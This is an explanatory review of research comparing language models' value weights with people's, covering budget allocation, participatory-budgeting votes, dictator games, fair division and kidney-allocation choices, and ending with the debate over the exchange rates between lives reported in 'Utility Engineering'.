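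Another survey by YouGov, for the British think tank IPPR, asked people in Britain, France and Denmark what their governments should cut to fund other areas. Britons chose unemployment benefit and parental-leave pay, while the first choice of the French and Danes was defence. People in all three countries wanted to reduce child benefit and increase state pensions. Again, the models' pension shares are far from what people asked for. The models' high spending on employment also fits poorly with the British answers, though that area includes services as well as benefits.

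For the Program for Public Consultation's *National Survey Finds Americans Favor a Federal Budget Completely Different*, University of Maryland researchers asked 1,214 American adults in May and June 2025 to set an entire federal budget. Participants read briefings and arguments from both sides, then changed various taxes and spending in more than 30 areas. After each change, they saw the effect on the deficit.

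The majority's choices reduced the deficit by $703 billion, and more than 90% of that came from higher taxes. The majority cut core defence spending by $60 billion but homeland security by only $1 billion. It made no cuts to medical and scientific research, and 54% of participants maintained or increased spending on Medicaid, the health programme for people with low incomes.

A cut task would force these people to cut services, which they mostly avoided. If a model must bring a list down to a fixed sum and people may raise taxes instead, the model will appear more willing to cut services, even if it values them as highly as people do. For a fair comparison, both need the same ways to close the gap. The Maryland totals seem to combine the majority's choice on each question, so they may not match any one participant's budget.

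### Why the size of a gap is not enough

When a model's budget differs from what a citizen wants, the citizen may care more about some differences than others, so adding them up can be misleading. The Spain–Germany study used the mean absolute deviation, which averages the size of the differences across areas and ignores their direction. By that measure, three points too little for health counts the same as three points too much for community life.

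*How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* tests whether people think this way. The researchers asked Israelis for their ideal division of a budget, then had them choose between pairs of other budgets. In the paper's example, someone's ideal split among three areas is 50–30–20. The table compares three alternatives.

| Budget | Sum of the gaps | Sum of the squared gaps | Lowest funding as a share of the ideal |
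|---|---|---|---|
| 41–30–29 | 18 | 162 | 82% |
| 43–40–17 | 20 | 158 | 85% |
| 43–26–31 | 22 | 186 | 86% |

The first budget has the smallest total gap. The second is best if large gaps matter disproportionately, because squaring gives them more weight. The third is best for someone who judges a budget by its worst-funded area. One model's budget could therefore be closer to the citizen's ideal than another model's by one measure but further away by a different one.

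None of the usual measures of distance from a person's ideal budget predicted people's choices well. In polls that set two measures against each other, only about 42% of participants consistently followed either one. People were much more predictable when one budget was closer to their ideal in at least one area and no further away in any other: 79 of 87 chose the closer budget at least 90% of the time. A model that moves towards a person's ideal in every area has therefore very likely improved its budget. If it moves closer on pensions but further away on health, judging whether the budget improved requires deciding how much each area matters.

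The researchers then tested whether people treat equal gaps in different areas the same way. They moved the same pattern of increases and cuts from one area to another, which shouldn't change people's choices if only the size of the gaps matters. Only 8 of 73 people answered consistently in all four sets of questions. In a similar test that swapped increases and cuts, 3 of 61 were consistent in all six sets.

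Careless answers could explain some of this, so a further poll gives better evidence. It included only people who wanted to give two areas the same amount. Someone whose ideal was 40–30–30 might have to choose between 40–15–45 and 40–45–15. If only the size of the gaps from the ideal mattered, that person would have no preference. But 13 of 31 people favoured the same area in all ten questions, which someone answering at random would do about once in 500 attempts. These people clearly minded a cut to one area more than a cut to the other, even though they wanted to fund both equally.

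A person's ideal budget shows how they would divide the money, but not which shortfall they would accept first. Fixed weights for each area didn't reliably predict that either, because only 12 of 65 people ranked the areas consistently when the size and direction of the changes varied. A single table of value weights may therefore be too simple even for the people researchers compare a model with.

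### Voting on 24 projects in Zurich

Local votes are closer to the community centre's list because people choose among separate projects with prices. In an early comparison, *LLM Voting* (Yang, Dailisan and colleagues, 2024) used the votes of 180 university students in an online experiment about Zurich. The experiment had a budget of 60,000 Swiss francs and 24 projects, one for each combination of four districts, three themes (nature, culture and transport) and two prices (5,000 and 10,000 francs). The researchers then simulated 180 voters with GPT-4 Turbo and another 180 with Llama 2 70B. Both models are long out of date, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

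In the main version, each voter chose exactly five projects. The researchers compared individual ballots using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of projects on both ballots by the number on at least one. Two five-project ballots that share two projects score 2/8, or 0.25. The researchers compared the final rankings using Kendall's τ, which, leaving ties aside, is the share of project pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

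In another version, the researchers gave each model voter a description based on one student's survey answers, such as the student's district and interest in transport.

| Model | Individual ballots, no description | Individual ballots, with description | Final ranking, no description | Final ranking, with description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.14 | 0.21 | −0.04 | 0.12 |

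Two random ballots of five projects would have an average Jaccard score of about 0.13. Without a description, Llama's ballots were hardly better than chance, and GPT-4's were only slightly better. GPT-4's ranking did better than its ballots because individual differences partly cancel out when votes are added up. With descriptions, its ranking put about 77% of project pairs in the same order as the students did.

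The descriptions also led GPT-4 to exaggerate the students' preferences. The students gave nearly half of their votes to projects in their own district and nearly half to their favourite theme. GPT-4 gave both a larger share, as if each description alone decided the vote. Without a description, it strongly favoured transport, especially cycling, perhaps because the prompt said the voter was a student. Llama favoured projects for children.

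The order of the list affected the models' votes, although neither model simply preferred the first projects. When the researchers reversed the list, Llama's final ranking had a τ of −0.2 with its original ranking. GPT-4's ranking changed less, but when the researchers kept the order and reversed the projects' ID numbers, some of its least popular projects rose sharply. Each vote came with a convincing explanation, so the problem was visible only in the totals. The students all saw the same order, so nobody knows how much a reversed list would have changed their votes.

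The type of ballot also affected the rankings. The students and models also voted by approving any number of projects, dividing ten points, or ranking five projects. The average τ between the rankings from the four ballots was 0.81 for the students, 0.71 for GPT-4 and 0.45 for Llama. Llama often assigned more than ten points, so some of its inconsistency came from poor arithmetic.

Yang and colleagues also conclude that the models gave more weight to cost than the students did, because Llama tended to choose cheap projects while the students favoured expensive ones. This is weak evidence about value for money, because neither Llama nor the students had any reason to save. Even five of the most expensive projects cost only 50,000 francs in total, so no ballot of five could exceed the 60,000-franc budget. The full list cost 180,000 francs, so a knapsack ballot would have forced both the students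 and the models to consider prices.

Raising the temperature made the models' votes more varied but didn't make them more like the students' votes. At a temperature of 1, GPT-4's votes varied much less than the students' did. Raising the temperature to 1.5 increased the average difference between GPT-4's ballots from 0.44 to 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the match with the students' ranking fell slightly, from 0.39 to 0.37. Asking the models to reflect on their interests before voting had almost no effect on agreement.

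### Changing the ballot in Aarau

Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024) published a larger study, *Generative AI voting*, soon afterwards. They used data from a real participatory-budgeting vote held in the Swiss town of Aarau in 2023, a hypothetical vote in a survey of the town's voters, and three American presidential elections. They gave six models, including GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1, a description of each voter and asked how that person would vote.

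The researchers measured agreement by comparing the options on two ballots in pairs and counting the matches. On average, the models matched 84.5% of individual choices in the American elections, 28.0% in the survey and 5.7% in the real Aarau vote. These figures aren't directly comparable, because a random guess between two candidates is right half the time, while a long list of projects allows many more ways to disagree. The descriptions of American voters also included their political views, which are a strong clue to how they vote.

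GPT-4o mini had the highest individual agreement of the six language models, but a conventional machine-learning model trained on voters' characteristics did slightly better. Removing information about which kinds of projects a voter liked caused the largest drop in agreement, 18.1%, compared with 3.5% for removing information about political interest.

The researchers also checked whether choices stayed the same when the ballot changed. People's choices on different ballots agreed 97.1% of the time, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o mini, 72.1% for GPT-3.5, 71.2% for Gemini and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B. Llama's answers were easier to repeat because it kept choosing from a small set of projects regardless of the voter's description, so its lead over the other models isn't a sign of firmer values.

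The winning projects matched much better than the individual ballots did, especially when the researchers counted votes with a proportional rule. One such rule, the method of equal shares, gives every voter an equal part of the budget to spend on projects they supported. This rule and a similar one produced an average match of 69.9% between human and model outcomes, well above the result for the usual method of funding the most popular projects first. Cheap projects need little support to win under equal shares, so they tend to win even when the voters change. Much of the match may therefore come from the counting rule, and a town could get similar winners from a model that misjudged most of its residents.

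Nobody seems to have repeated the Zurich or Aarau comparison with models released in 2026. In the participatory-budgeting benchmark described earlier, which also used older models, Damle and Faltings reported an overlap of only 0.31 to 0.47 with the quarter of projects that received the most votes. *Algorithmic Shortlisting in Participatory Budgeting* (2025) comes closest to a newer test. It has GPT-4o mini and Mistral Large 3 use the name, cost and district of projects from Toulouse, Wrocław and Warsaw to predict how many votes each will get. A model could predict those totals well from the usual popularity of parks and playgrounds but still choose quite different projects when given a budget.

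## Comparing how scarce goods are shared among people

When the community centre chooses between cutting the ramp and cutting the books, it also chooses whether wheelchair users lose access or readers lose out. A model's choice of cut can therefore depend on how it weighs people against each other, as well as how it weighs ramps against books. It might aim for the greatest total benefit, or try to keep any group from falling far behind.

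Researchers have looked for models' value weights by asking them to divide goods, money and donor kidneys among people. There is never enough in these tasks to give everyone what they want, but they aren't cut tasks because they have no list of priced items to fit within a budget.

### Four principles that disagree

Suppose a choir and a chess club both want the centre's hall, which is free on three evenings. The choir values Monday at 45, Wednesday at 20 and Friday at 35. The chess club values them at 35, 40 and 25. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) uses these numbers to show how common principles of fairness conflict.

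| Choir gets | Chess club gets | Value to choir and club | Total | Principle it satisfies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, Friday | Wednesday | 80 and 40 | 120 | Greatest total benefit |
| Monday | Wednesday, Friday | 45 and 65 | 110 | Priority to the worst off |
| Monday | Wednesday | 45 and 40 | 85 | Envy-freeness |
| Friday | Monday | 35 and 35 | 70 | Equal shares |

A chooser who wants the greatest total weights both groups' benefits equally, while one who gives priority to the worst off puts all the weight on the group that has less.

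An allocation is envy-free if nobody would rather have someone else's share. In the first row, the chess club values its own evening at 40 and the choir's two evenings at 60, so it envies the choir. In the second row, the choir envies the chess club. Using all three evenings always leaves at least one group envious, so avoiding envy means leaving the hall empty for an evening. Sharing equally loses even more value here, because it leaves Wednesday unused, although the chess club values that evening most.

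### Dividing goods, with and without money

Hosseini and Khanna took ten problems of this kind from Dorothea Herreiner and Clemens Puppe's 2007 study of people and asked four models that are now old (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B) for the fairest allocation, 100 times per problem.

Some of the problems include money, which can make up for an uneven division of goods. In one, three people share three items and 5 units of money.

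| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Person B | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Person C | 50 | 5 | 45 |

If A takes item 1, B takes item 2 and C takes item 3, their shares are worth 45, 40 and 45. Giving the money to B brings everyone to 45, but C would still rather have A's item, which C values at 50. Giving the money to C removes the envy but leaves B with 40. The choice of who gets the money therefore distinguishes a preference for equal shares from a preference for envy-freeness.

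In the 2007 study, 55.1% of people gave the money to B, which made the shares equal. GPT-4o did so in 8% of its answers, Gemini in 2%, and the other two models never did. The envy-free division was the choice of 12.7% of people. Gemini chose it in 4% of its answers, and no other model chose it.

The pattern was similar in problems without money. In one problem with a single perfectly equal allocation, 32.6% of people proposed it, while GPT-4o did so in one of 100 answers and the other models never did. The models did better at avoiding envy. Across all ten problems, 51.1% of Claude's allocations were envy-free, compared with 43.8% of people's.

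These results suggest that models give less weight to equality than people do, but GPT-4o and Claude usually chose equal allocations when given a menu of options. Hosseini and Khanna turned people's most common answers to five problems into lists of four or five options and asked each model to pick the fairest. GPT-4o chose the equal allocation more than 60% of the time on every problem, and Claude chose it more than 70% of the time on all but one. Gemini and Llama still chose it in less than 2% of their answers. Gemini most often picked the option with the greatest total benefit.

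GPT-4o and Claude therefore seem to have favoured equal shares but been unable to find them. In their explanations, the models often handed out items one at a time to whoever valued them highly, a method that seldom produces equal totals. Telling the models to care about minimising inequality barely helped. Only GPT-4o then produced the intended allocations at a noticeable rate, about 17%.

Gemini and Llama passed over equal shares even when a menu listed them and no search was needed, which makes it more likely that their values really differ from people's. But people proposed their own allocations and never chose from these menus. On the problem where about a third of people proposed equal shares, GPT-4o and Claude picked them from the menu more than 80% of the time, and it isn't clear whether people given the same menu would have picked them as often.

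### Money for a stranger

A simpler way to measure concern for others is to have a model divide money between itself and someone else. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a US Federal Reserve working paper, tested ten models this way, all with weights anyone can download. Most were small, and none is among today's strongest.

In this version of the dictator game, player A offers player B a share *p* of a pot. A keeps the rest if B accepts and the whole pot if B refuses. A selfish player A should offer nothing, because A has no reason to fear a refusal.

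Most models offered close to half the pot. Its size made no real difference to the offer, but the model's role sometimes did. In one version the model advised player A, in another the prompt addressed it directly as a player, and in a third it read about players A and B and then took A's part. The table gives the approximate offers implied by the researchers' regressions.

| Model | Advising A | Addressed as a player | Taking A's part |
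|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 20% | 2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 46% | 45% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 16% | 44% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 29% | 51% |
| Phi-4 Reasoning | 30% | 36% | 44% |
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 51% | 54% |

Scout shared almost equally when the money was its own but advised someone else to keep nearly all of theirs. These answers are consistent, since an adviser has good reason to put its client's interests first. But a weight estimated from how a model divides its own money may not apply when it helps a manager with a budget.

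To turn the offers into weights, Cook and colleagues used a formula that Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999. It assumes that people like money but dislike inequality in either direction. With a pot of 1, an offer of *p* is worth this much to player A:

*v*(*p*) = (1 − *p*) − *α* × max(1 − 2*p*, 0) − *β* × max(2*p* − 1, 0)

The first term is the money A keeps. The weight *α* applies when A ends up with more than B, and *β* applies when B ends up with more. Fehr and Schmidt used the two letters the other way round, so comparisons between papers are easy to misread. The researchers also added random variation, as in the logit model, to allow for inconsistent offers.

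Offering B an extra dollar costs A a dollar but narrows A's lead by two dollars, which is worth 2*α* to A. A therefore does best by offering nothing if *α* is below 0.5 and half if it is above 0.5. Offering more than half never makes sense, because A then loses money and also falls behind B.

The paper reports *α* as a logarithm. Converted back, it is between 1.5 and 3.7 for eight of the nine models with estimates, and 0.17 for Llama 4 Maverick. The researchers couldn't fit the formula to Gemma 3's choices because it always offered nothing. For people, they cite Salvatore Nunnari and Massimiliano Pozzi's 2022 review of experiments, which gives weights of about 0.42 and 0.49. Both are lower than the eight models' values, so those models are more averse to being ahead than people are, even if the two papers use *α* for different weights.

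The size of the gap is less certain. Half is the best offer for any *α* above 0.5, so the estimate depends on the pattern of the model's occasional other offers. A human average just below 0.5 may also combine people who would share equally with others who would keep everything. The evidence on *β* is indirect, since player A has no reason to offer more than half whatever *β* is.

Some of the generosity may also have come from confusing the dictator game with the ultimatum game. Phi-4 explained an offer of 40% by referring to research in which players commonly accept offers of 40% to 50%. Acceptance matters in the ultimatum game, where a refusal leaves both players with nothing. In the dictator game, A keeps the whole pot if B refuses, so a model that offers more to win B's agreement is applying the wrong rules.

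Cook and colleagues then hid the game's social setting. In one version, a currency trader can offer a $100,000 position to an institutional buyer at a discount. If the buyer declines, the trader sells at full price. The discount replaces the offer, and the trader's payoffs match those in the original game. Models generally offered less as the setting became more anonymous and technical, and both Llama 4 models offered no discount in the trading version.

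A discount for a financial institution isn't much like a gift to a person, although the researchers treat the two as the same problem. They note that people also give less as social distance grows. The new setting gives the chooser a reason to act differently, which a change from gain to loss wording does not. It also made the models less likely to recall published research on the game, so the drop in offers may have more than one cause.

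Similarly, a model choosing what to cut from a budget might keep a ramp when the list mentions the wheelchair users who need it, but cut it when it is listed as "building works, item 4".

### Accepting a share and wanting to keep it

Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, tested what models would accept, whereas dictator games test what they would give. They took questions that 150 people had already answered and put them to every model in the same order, collecting about 1,500 answers from each model.

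In each question, the chooser is one of four pirates dividing ten pieces of treasure. In one example, the chooser values the whole treasure at $236 and their own share, a trophy and a jacket, at $73. This share is proportional, meaning that it is at least as large as an equal fraction of the total, which here is $59. The chooser might still prefer another pirate's share.

When items can't be split, a fully envy-free or proportional division may not exist. Researchers therefore also use looser standards, such as requiring that any envy would disappear if one item were removed from the envied person's share. Han and colleagues included divisions that met only these looser standards.

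Models and people ranked the fairness standards in a similar order, with envy-free shares at the top, but models distinguished between them more sharply. When models could see everyone's share, most accepted envy-free shares more often than people did and all other shares less often. People accepted shares that met only a looser standard about half the time, while the most advanced reasoning models almost never did.

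Han and colleagues conclude that models apply a stricter standard of fairness, but this depends heavily on what participants were asked. Some said whether their share was acceptable. Others chose to keep it or swap with another pirate, and the researchers counted keeping it as judging it fair.

| Chooser | Found the share acceptable | Kept the share when offered a swap |
|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 31% |
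| Phi-4 14B | 63% | 26% |
| DeepSeek 70B | 58% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43% | 27% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 42% | 28% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25% | 46% |

On the swap question, every model except DeepSeek-R1 came within five percentage points of people. The large gaps appear only on the question of whether a share is acceptable. People seem to accept many shares that they would trade for something better, while GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave nearly the same answers to both questions. Models and people can still disagree about particular shares when their totals are similar, but the table gives little reason to think models are stricter in general.

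The distinction matters for budgets because residents often have to live with plans none of them would have chosen. A model that rejects every plan except its ideal one could block a compromise that residents would accept.

On individual questions, the models agreed with people between 55% and 67% of the time. Phi-4, a small model, had the highest rate at 67%, and GPT-5.6 Terra, the newest model, agreed 61% of the time. Phi-4's most common answer matched people's most common answer 82% of the time, compared with 68% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Agreement was highest for very large and very small shares, where people also agreed most with each other.

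The swaps give some evidence about concern for others. In one version, participants could see how much the other pirates valued each share. When a swap would leave both sides at least as well off, people took it less than half the time, while every model took it more than 80% of the time. Most models never made a swap that left them worse off and helped the other pirate, but a substantial fraction of people did. Han and colleagues regard these swaps as consistent with generosity. They could also be mistakes, since people had to compare many numbers and passed up many swaps that would have left neither side worse off.

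These results and the dictator games don't support a general claim that models are more generous than people. Many models offer a stranger half of a pot but favor their own interests when the question presents a trade. In the written reasoning of three models, the standard depended largely on the question. When asked if a share was acceptable, they mostly checked for a fair fraction or for envy, and when offered a swap, they mostly considered their own gain.

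### Two patients and one kidney

In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025), the chooser decides which of two patients gets the only available kidney, and has nothing to gain from the choice. The study compares eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-R1, with people who had faced the same choices in earlier studies.

When the patients differed only in age or in how much they drank before their diagnosis, the models generally favoured the younger patient or the lighter drinker, as most people did. They agreed with people less consistently when the difference was the number of family members who depended on the patient. Claude preferred the patient with fewer dependants, the opposite of what most people chose. GPT-4o and the DeepSeek models matched people on that question, but not when the patients also differed in other ways.

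A second set of choices shows how the features trade off. Patients were 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. In total, 289 people compared every pair of the eight resulting kinds of patient. People generally gave age more weight than drinking. Most models did the opposite, although Gemini 1.5 Pro followed the human order. The paper is inconsistent about the DeepSeek models, putting drinking first in one passage and age first in another.

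Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B always chose the lighter drinker, even when that person was 70 and had had cancer and the other was a healthy 30-year-old who drank more. Drinking therefore had more weight in their choices than age and health combined. The choices don't show how much more, so they can't be used to estimate an exchange rate between drinking and years of age, as other researchers have done for lives of different nationalities.

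People's priorities were more flexible. They usually chose a younger patient over one who drank less, but might choose the older patient if the younger one both drank heavily and had had cancer. A model can therefore agree with people about each feature separately and still choose differently when the features conflict, as they nearly always do on a budget list.

Dickerson and colleagues also let people and models flip a coin instead of choosing a patient. People used the coin on most kinds of questions, but models rarely did. Of the models, Claude used it most, though still much less than people. Replacing the coin with other options, such as saying that both patients deserved the kidney or asking for more information, made little difference for most models.

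### Blame and the lottery

A year later, models facing a similar decision did almost the reverse. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026), the chooser could give a kidney to a patient who had never harmed their health, give it to one who had smoked, drunk heavily or taken drugs, or let chance decide. The researchers tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, and compared their choices with those of people in an earlier study.

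| Chooser | Gave the kidney to the patient with no harmful habit |
|---|---|
| People | 67.6% |
| Models without extended reasoning | 24.7% |
| Models with extended reasoning | 9.4% |

Only 3.2% of people gave the kidney to the patient with the harmful habit, and about 29% left the choice to chance. Most models left it to chance in nearly every run. But Llama 4 Scout never did, and almost always chose the patient without the habit, while GPT-5.4 mini chose the patient with the habit about 20% of the time.

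The models didn't treat the second patient as blameless. In a related set of scenarios, people and models rated patients' responsibility for their own habits almost identically, at 4.42 and 4.43 out of 5. But models agreed more strongly that deciding by behaviour would be unfair, averaging 5.6 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.9 for people.

Models' choices also depended more than people's on whether the patient with a harmful habit had known the risks. Models without extended reasoning chose the patient with no harmful habit 37.4% of the time when the other patient had known the risks, but only 12.6% of the time when that patient had no easy way to find out, while people's decisions changed little.

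The models in the earlier study had penalised drinkers heavily, so the two studies seem to conflict. Hosseini and colleagues think the scenarios explain the difference. Their two patients differed only in a habit that did not affect the medical outlook, so a model that chose by habit could only be assigning blame. In the earlier study, a model might have avoided heavy drinkers because it predicted that the transplant would work less well for them. If so, the weight on drinking partly reflected a medical prediction.

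A test with other treatments weakly supports this explanation. When smoking made recovery from a hip replacement harder, models favoured the non-smoker in 23% of cases, compared with 16% for kidneys and 12% for lung cancer treatment. The rise wasn't statistically significant, and a few models accounted for most of it. The later study also used mostly newer models, which may explain part of the change.

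Newer models that choose the lottery in nearly every run have a firm preference for it, whereas a person who flips a coin may be torn between two patients. In written reasoning, models that had rated the patient highly responsible usually acknowledged that responsibility, then set it aside in favour of equal treatment. Researchers who drop "random" answers before estimating weights would therefore discard the clearest preference in the data.

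### When a majority becomes a certainty

People can be undecided individually or divided as a group. If half the public firmly favours one patient and half firmly favours the other, nobody would want to flip a coin to decide, but the public has no clear preference. A model that nearly always gives the same answer doesn't reflect either the indecision or the division.

In the first set of kidney choices, 17.3% of people's answers differed from the most common answer to the question. When the researchers ran each model repeatedly, the equivalent share ranged from 0.2% for Llama 3.3 to 6.3% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model's answers varied much less than the public's, including on the questions where its answer matched the majority's.

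Suppose 70% of people would give a kidney to the younger of two patients, and hospitals face 1,000 such choices. If a different member of the public made each decision, about 300 kidneys would go to older patients. If every hospital followed a model that always picks the majority's option, none would, even though the model would agree with most people every time. Similarly, a slight majority against ramps could remove them from every community centre that used the model.

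This uniformity is defensible because patients in the same position should get the same treatment, and few people would want a hospital to decide by asking one random member of the public. A majority vote would also give every kidney to the younger patient, but it would show how many people disagreed. A model's answer looks the same whether the public splits 95–5 or 55–45, so a manager or doctor may not realise that a decision is controversial and needs more discussion.

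Training on human answers hasn't solved this. Han and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-4 on the pirates' judgements, and it mostly learned to repeat the most common answer. Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned four small models on 3,960 kidney decisions, including some where people had flipped a coin. The models started to flip coins too, but more than 60% of their flips were on questions where people had made a choice, and they didn't flip in more than three-quarters of the cases where people had.

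## What the weights mean and what they predict

Suppose a model's cuts imply a weight of 10 for the community centre's ramp and 3 for its garden. These weights summarise the model's choices but don't explain them. The model may consistently favour access over gardens, or it may be predicting that the manager or the residents do. Its training text may have contained more praise for accessibility than for gardening. Or the model may have no preference and have ranked the two only because the prompt required a choice.

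The explanation matters for using the weights because a stable preference should carry over to next year's list, but a guess about the manager should change when a different manager asks.

### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts that different changes to the task will move the ramp's weight.

| Explanation | What should move the weight |
|---|---|
| A stable value of the model | Very little, as long as the ramp does the same job |
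| A guess about the user or the public | New information about the manager or the residents |
| A trace of the training text | Different words for the same ramp |
| A product of forced choice | Permission to answer "no preference", or a new order |

Several explanations can be true at once. In the hotel-room study, for example, the models' values may reflect both guesses about the guest and hotel prices learned from text. The large housing shares in the Spanish and German budgets could also come from text, or from the layout of the list.

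A value learned from text is still a value, since people learn theirs from parents, books and neighbours. The training text is a rival explanation for a weight only if the weight changes when the same item is described in different words. An example would be a model that keeps a "wheelchair ramp" but cuts the same ramp when it is called a "concrete access structure".

### Exchange rates between lives

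The main dispute over what fitted weights mean concerns *Utility Engineering*, which argues that large models have value systems of their own. The study showed models two outcomes at a time, such as a 10% fall in global poverty and receiving a kayak, and asked which "implied state of the world" they would prefer. It told them to answer only "A" or "B". In the largest models, the chance that preferences among three outcomes were circular fell below 1%.

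To compare lives, the researchers asked about saving different numbers of people from different countries, then fitted a curve to each country's utilities:

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

Here *N* is the number of people saved, *b* is the utility of saving one person, and *a* measures how much the model responds to larger numbers. Because the curve is logarithmic, saving ten times as many people always adds about 2.3*a* to the utility, whether the number rises from 10 to 100 or from 10,000 to 100,000. The researchers left out any group whose utilities fitted the curve badly.

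If two countries have the same *a*, the model is indifferent between saving *N*₁ people from the first and *N*₂ from the second when:

*N*₁/*N*₂ = e^((*b*₂ − *b*₁)/*a*)

This ratio is the exchange rate. For GPT-4o, it was roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. According to the paper, the same model may deny any such preference if asked directly.

The exchange rate depends on the response to numbers as much as on the preference between countries. The next table uses made-up weights in which the second country's *b* is always 1.15 higher than the first's.

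| Response to numbers (*a*) | Exchange rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 10 to 1 |
| 0.25 | 99 to 1 |

A model that only slightly favours one country can have a huge exchange rate if it hardly distinguishes between saving 10 people and saving 100. Estimates of willingness to pay can be inflated in the same way when price hardly affects the model's choices. Small changes in the fitted utilities can also change the exchange rate a lot. For example, halving the utility gap between the two countries turns a rate of 10 to 1 into about 3 to 1.

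A direct check would be to ask the model many times whether to save ten Americans or one Japanese person. If the ten-to-one rate is right, the model should choose each option about half the time.

### What the question asked

Critics first objected that the inference went too far. The claim that GPT-4o would trade ten American lives for one Japanese life sounds like a prediction about its military advice or its recommendations to charities, but the evidence consists of one-letter answers to short questions about imaginary rescues. To support that prediction, researchers would have to test the model in those settings and vary people's nationalities.

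The question is also ambiguous, because a model could take it to be asking which piece of news is more welcome, without assuming that saving one group means letting the other die. News can also imply other facts about the world. For example, hearing that an American has recovered from malaria is partly bad news, because it suggests that malaria is spreading in the United States. This problem is probably smaller for the paper's questions, which mentioned only terminal illness, since that exists everywhere.

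One critic found some support for this interpretation when GPT-4o mini chose $30 over a stranger's rescue and said the money would benefit it directly. But this is weak evidence, because the model nearly always chose the rescue when one of the paper's researchers tried the same prompt.

A better test reran the paper's code with fuller descriptions. The original version might offer a choice between saving 600 Christians and saving 500 Muslims. The new version added to each option that the other group would die. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini then showed much weaker preferences between religions and between nationalities, although the rates still weren't exactly equal.

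The researcher replied that the original question deliberately compared each outcome with the world as it normally is. He said that spelling out the deaths describes different outcomes, so the utilities should differ. The paper's team had also tried several phrasings of the rescue question, he added, including one about people "who would otherwise die", and got very similar results. He argued that a preference between groups can be worrying even if the model never acts on it, just as most people would worry about someone who said they hated the citizens of a certain country.

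The reply supports the measurement but undermines the paper's most striking interpretation of it. If mentioning the deaths rightly changes the answers, the original rates compare how welcome two pieces of news are, not how many people from one group the model would sacrifice for another. This is less of a problem for cut tasks, because the budget makes clear that keeping the ramp means giving up something else.

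### Order effects and indifference

Another objection was that some answers depended more on the order of the options than on their content. *Utility Engineering* already asked every question in both orders and averaged the answers. An appendix added in response argues that models express indifference through order effects. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to pick A in both orders, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to pick B. Averaging turns either habit into a 50–50 split. For a wide range of models, it also made the fitted utilities better at predicting choices left out of the fitting.

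This is good evidence that the habit has little to do with the outcomes themselves. It is weaker evidence that models use the habit to express indifference, because an ordinary position bias would also decide close calls and have little effect on clear ones.

Averaging over the two orders preserves the direction of a preference but can understate its size. Suppose a model would choose the ramp over the garden 73% of the time if order had no effect, a difference of 1 on the logit scale. Now suppose that whichever option comes first gains 3 on that scale. The model then picks the ramp 98% of the time when it comes first and 12% when it comes second, for an average of 55%, which makes a moderate preference look like near-indifference. A logit model with a constant for position, like the one in the hotel-room study, would recover the original 73%.

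### Rankings hold up better than sizes

The researchers also tested whether the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini changed with how the questions were presented. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typos, relabelled the options, asked "Which of these choices would you select?" and placed the questions inside long software-engineering logs. The utilities from the different versions correlated strongly.

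These results show that the answers are not arbitrary, but they are weaker evidence about exchange rates. The paper's outcomes range from an asteroid strike to a free kayak, and a model will rank those in the same order under any sensible wording. A correlation across such a wide range can stay high even if the small gap between two countries doubles or disappears. The paper's wording changes were also milder than the critic's, which added information about who would die.

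*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* found a similar pattern in choices between investments. The researchers gave 12 models pairs of portfolios that differed in average return and risk. For models whose inner workings are open to inspection, they read the score the model gives each possible next word before choosing one, rather than sampling answers. Random variation in the output therefore can't explain changes in those scores.

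The models nearly always preferred a portfolio that was better on both counts, and their rankings rarely contradicted each other. But moving a portfolio to a different position could change its score. Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both others could also change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two, although the order of preference was fairly stable.

For the community centre, this would mean that adding an overpriced quote for the garden could change the measured weight of the ramp relative to the inspection, even if the model never chose that quote. It is therefore safer to claim that the model ranks the ramp above the garden than that it values the ramp three times as much.

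Some wording changes affect the ranking too. When another analyst applied the exchange-rate method to newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 valued "undocumented immigrants" more than any other group on an immigration list and "illegal aliens" less than any group except immigration officers. The two terms describe largely the same people. This result fits the training-text explanation, because the terms appear in very different kinds of writing. But the choice of term also suggests the asker's politics, so the model may have been giving the answer that person would want. Giving the model the same description of the asker with each term would help separate the two explanations.

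### What reasoning changes

In the same discussion with critics, the *Utility Engineering* researcher said that letting models reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to 1, though he gave no figures. He compared the results with and without reasoning to slow and fast thinking in people. He also agreed that the models don't have a single utility function, because the value a model assigns to an outcome depends on how much computation it can spend on the question.

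If the result holds, it greatly limits what the original rates can predict. An assistant advising a hospital or a charity would probably reason first, and its advice might then treat nationalities almost equally. The quick answers could still matter in products that skip reasoning to save time or money.

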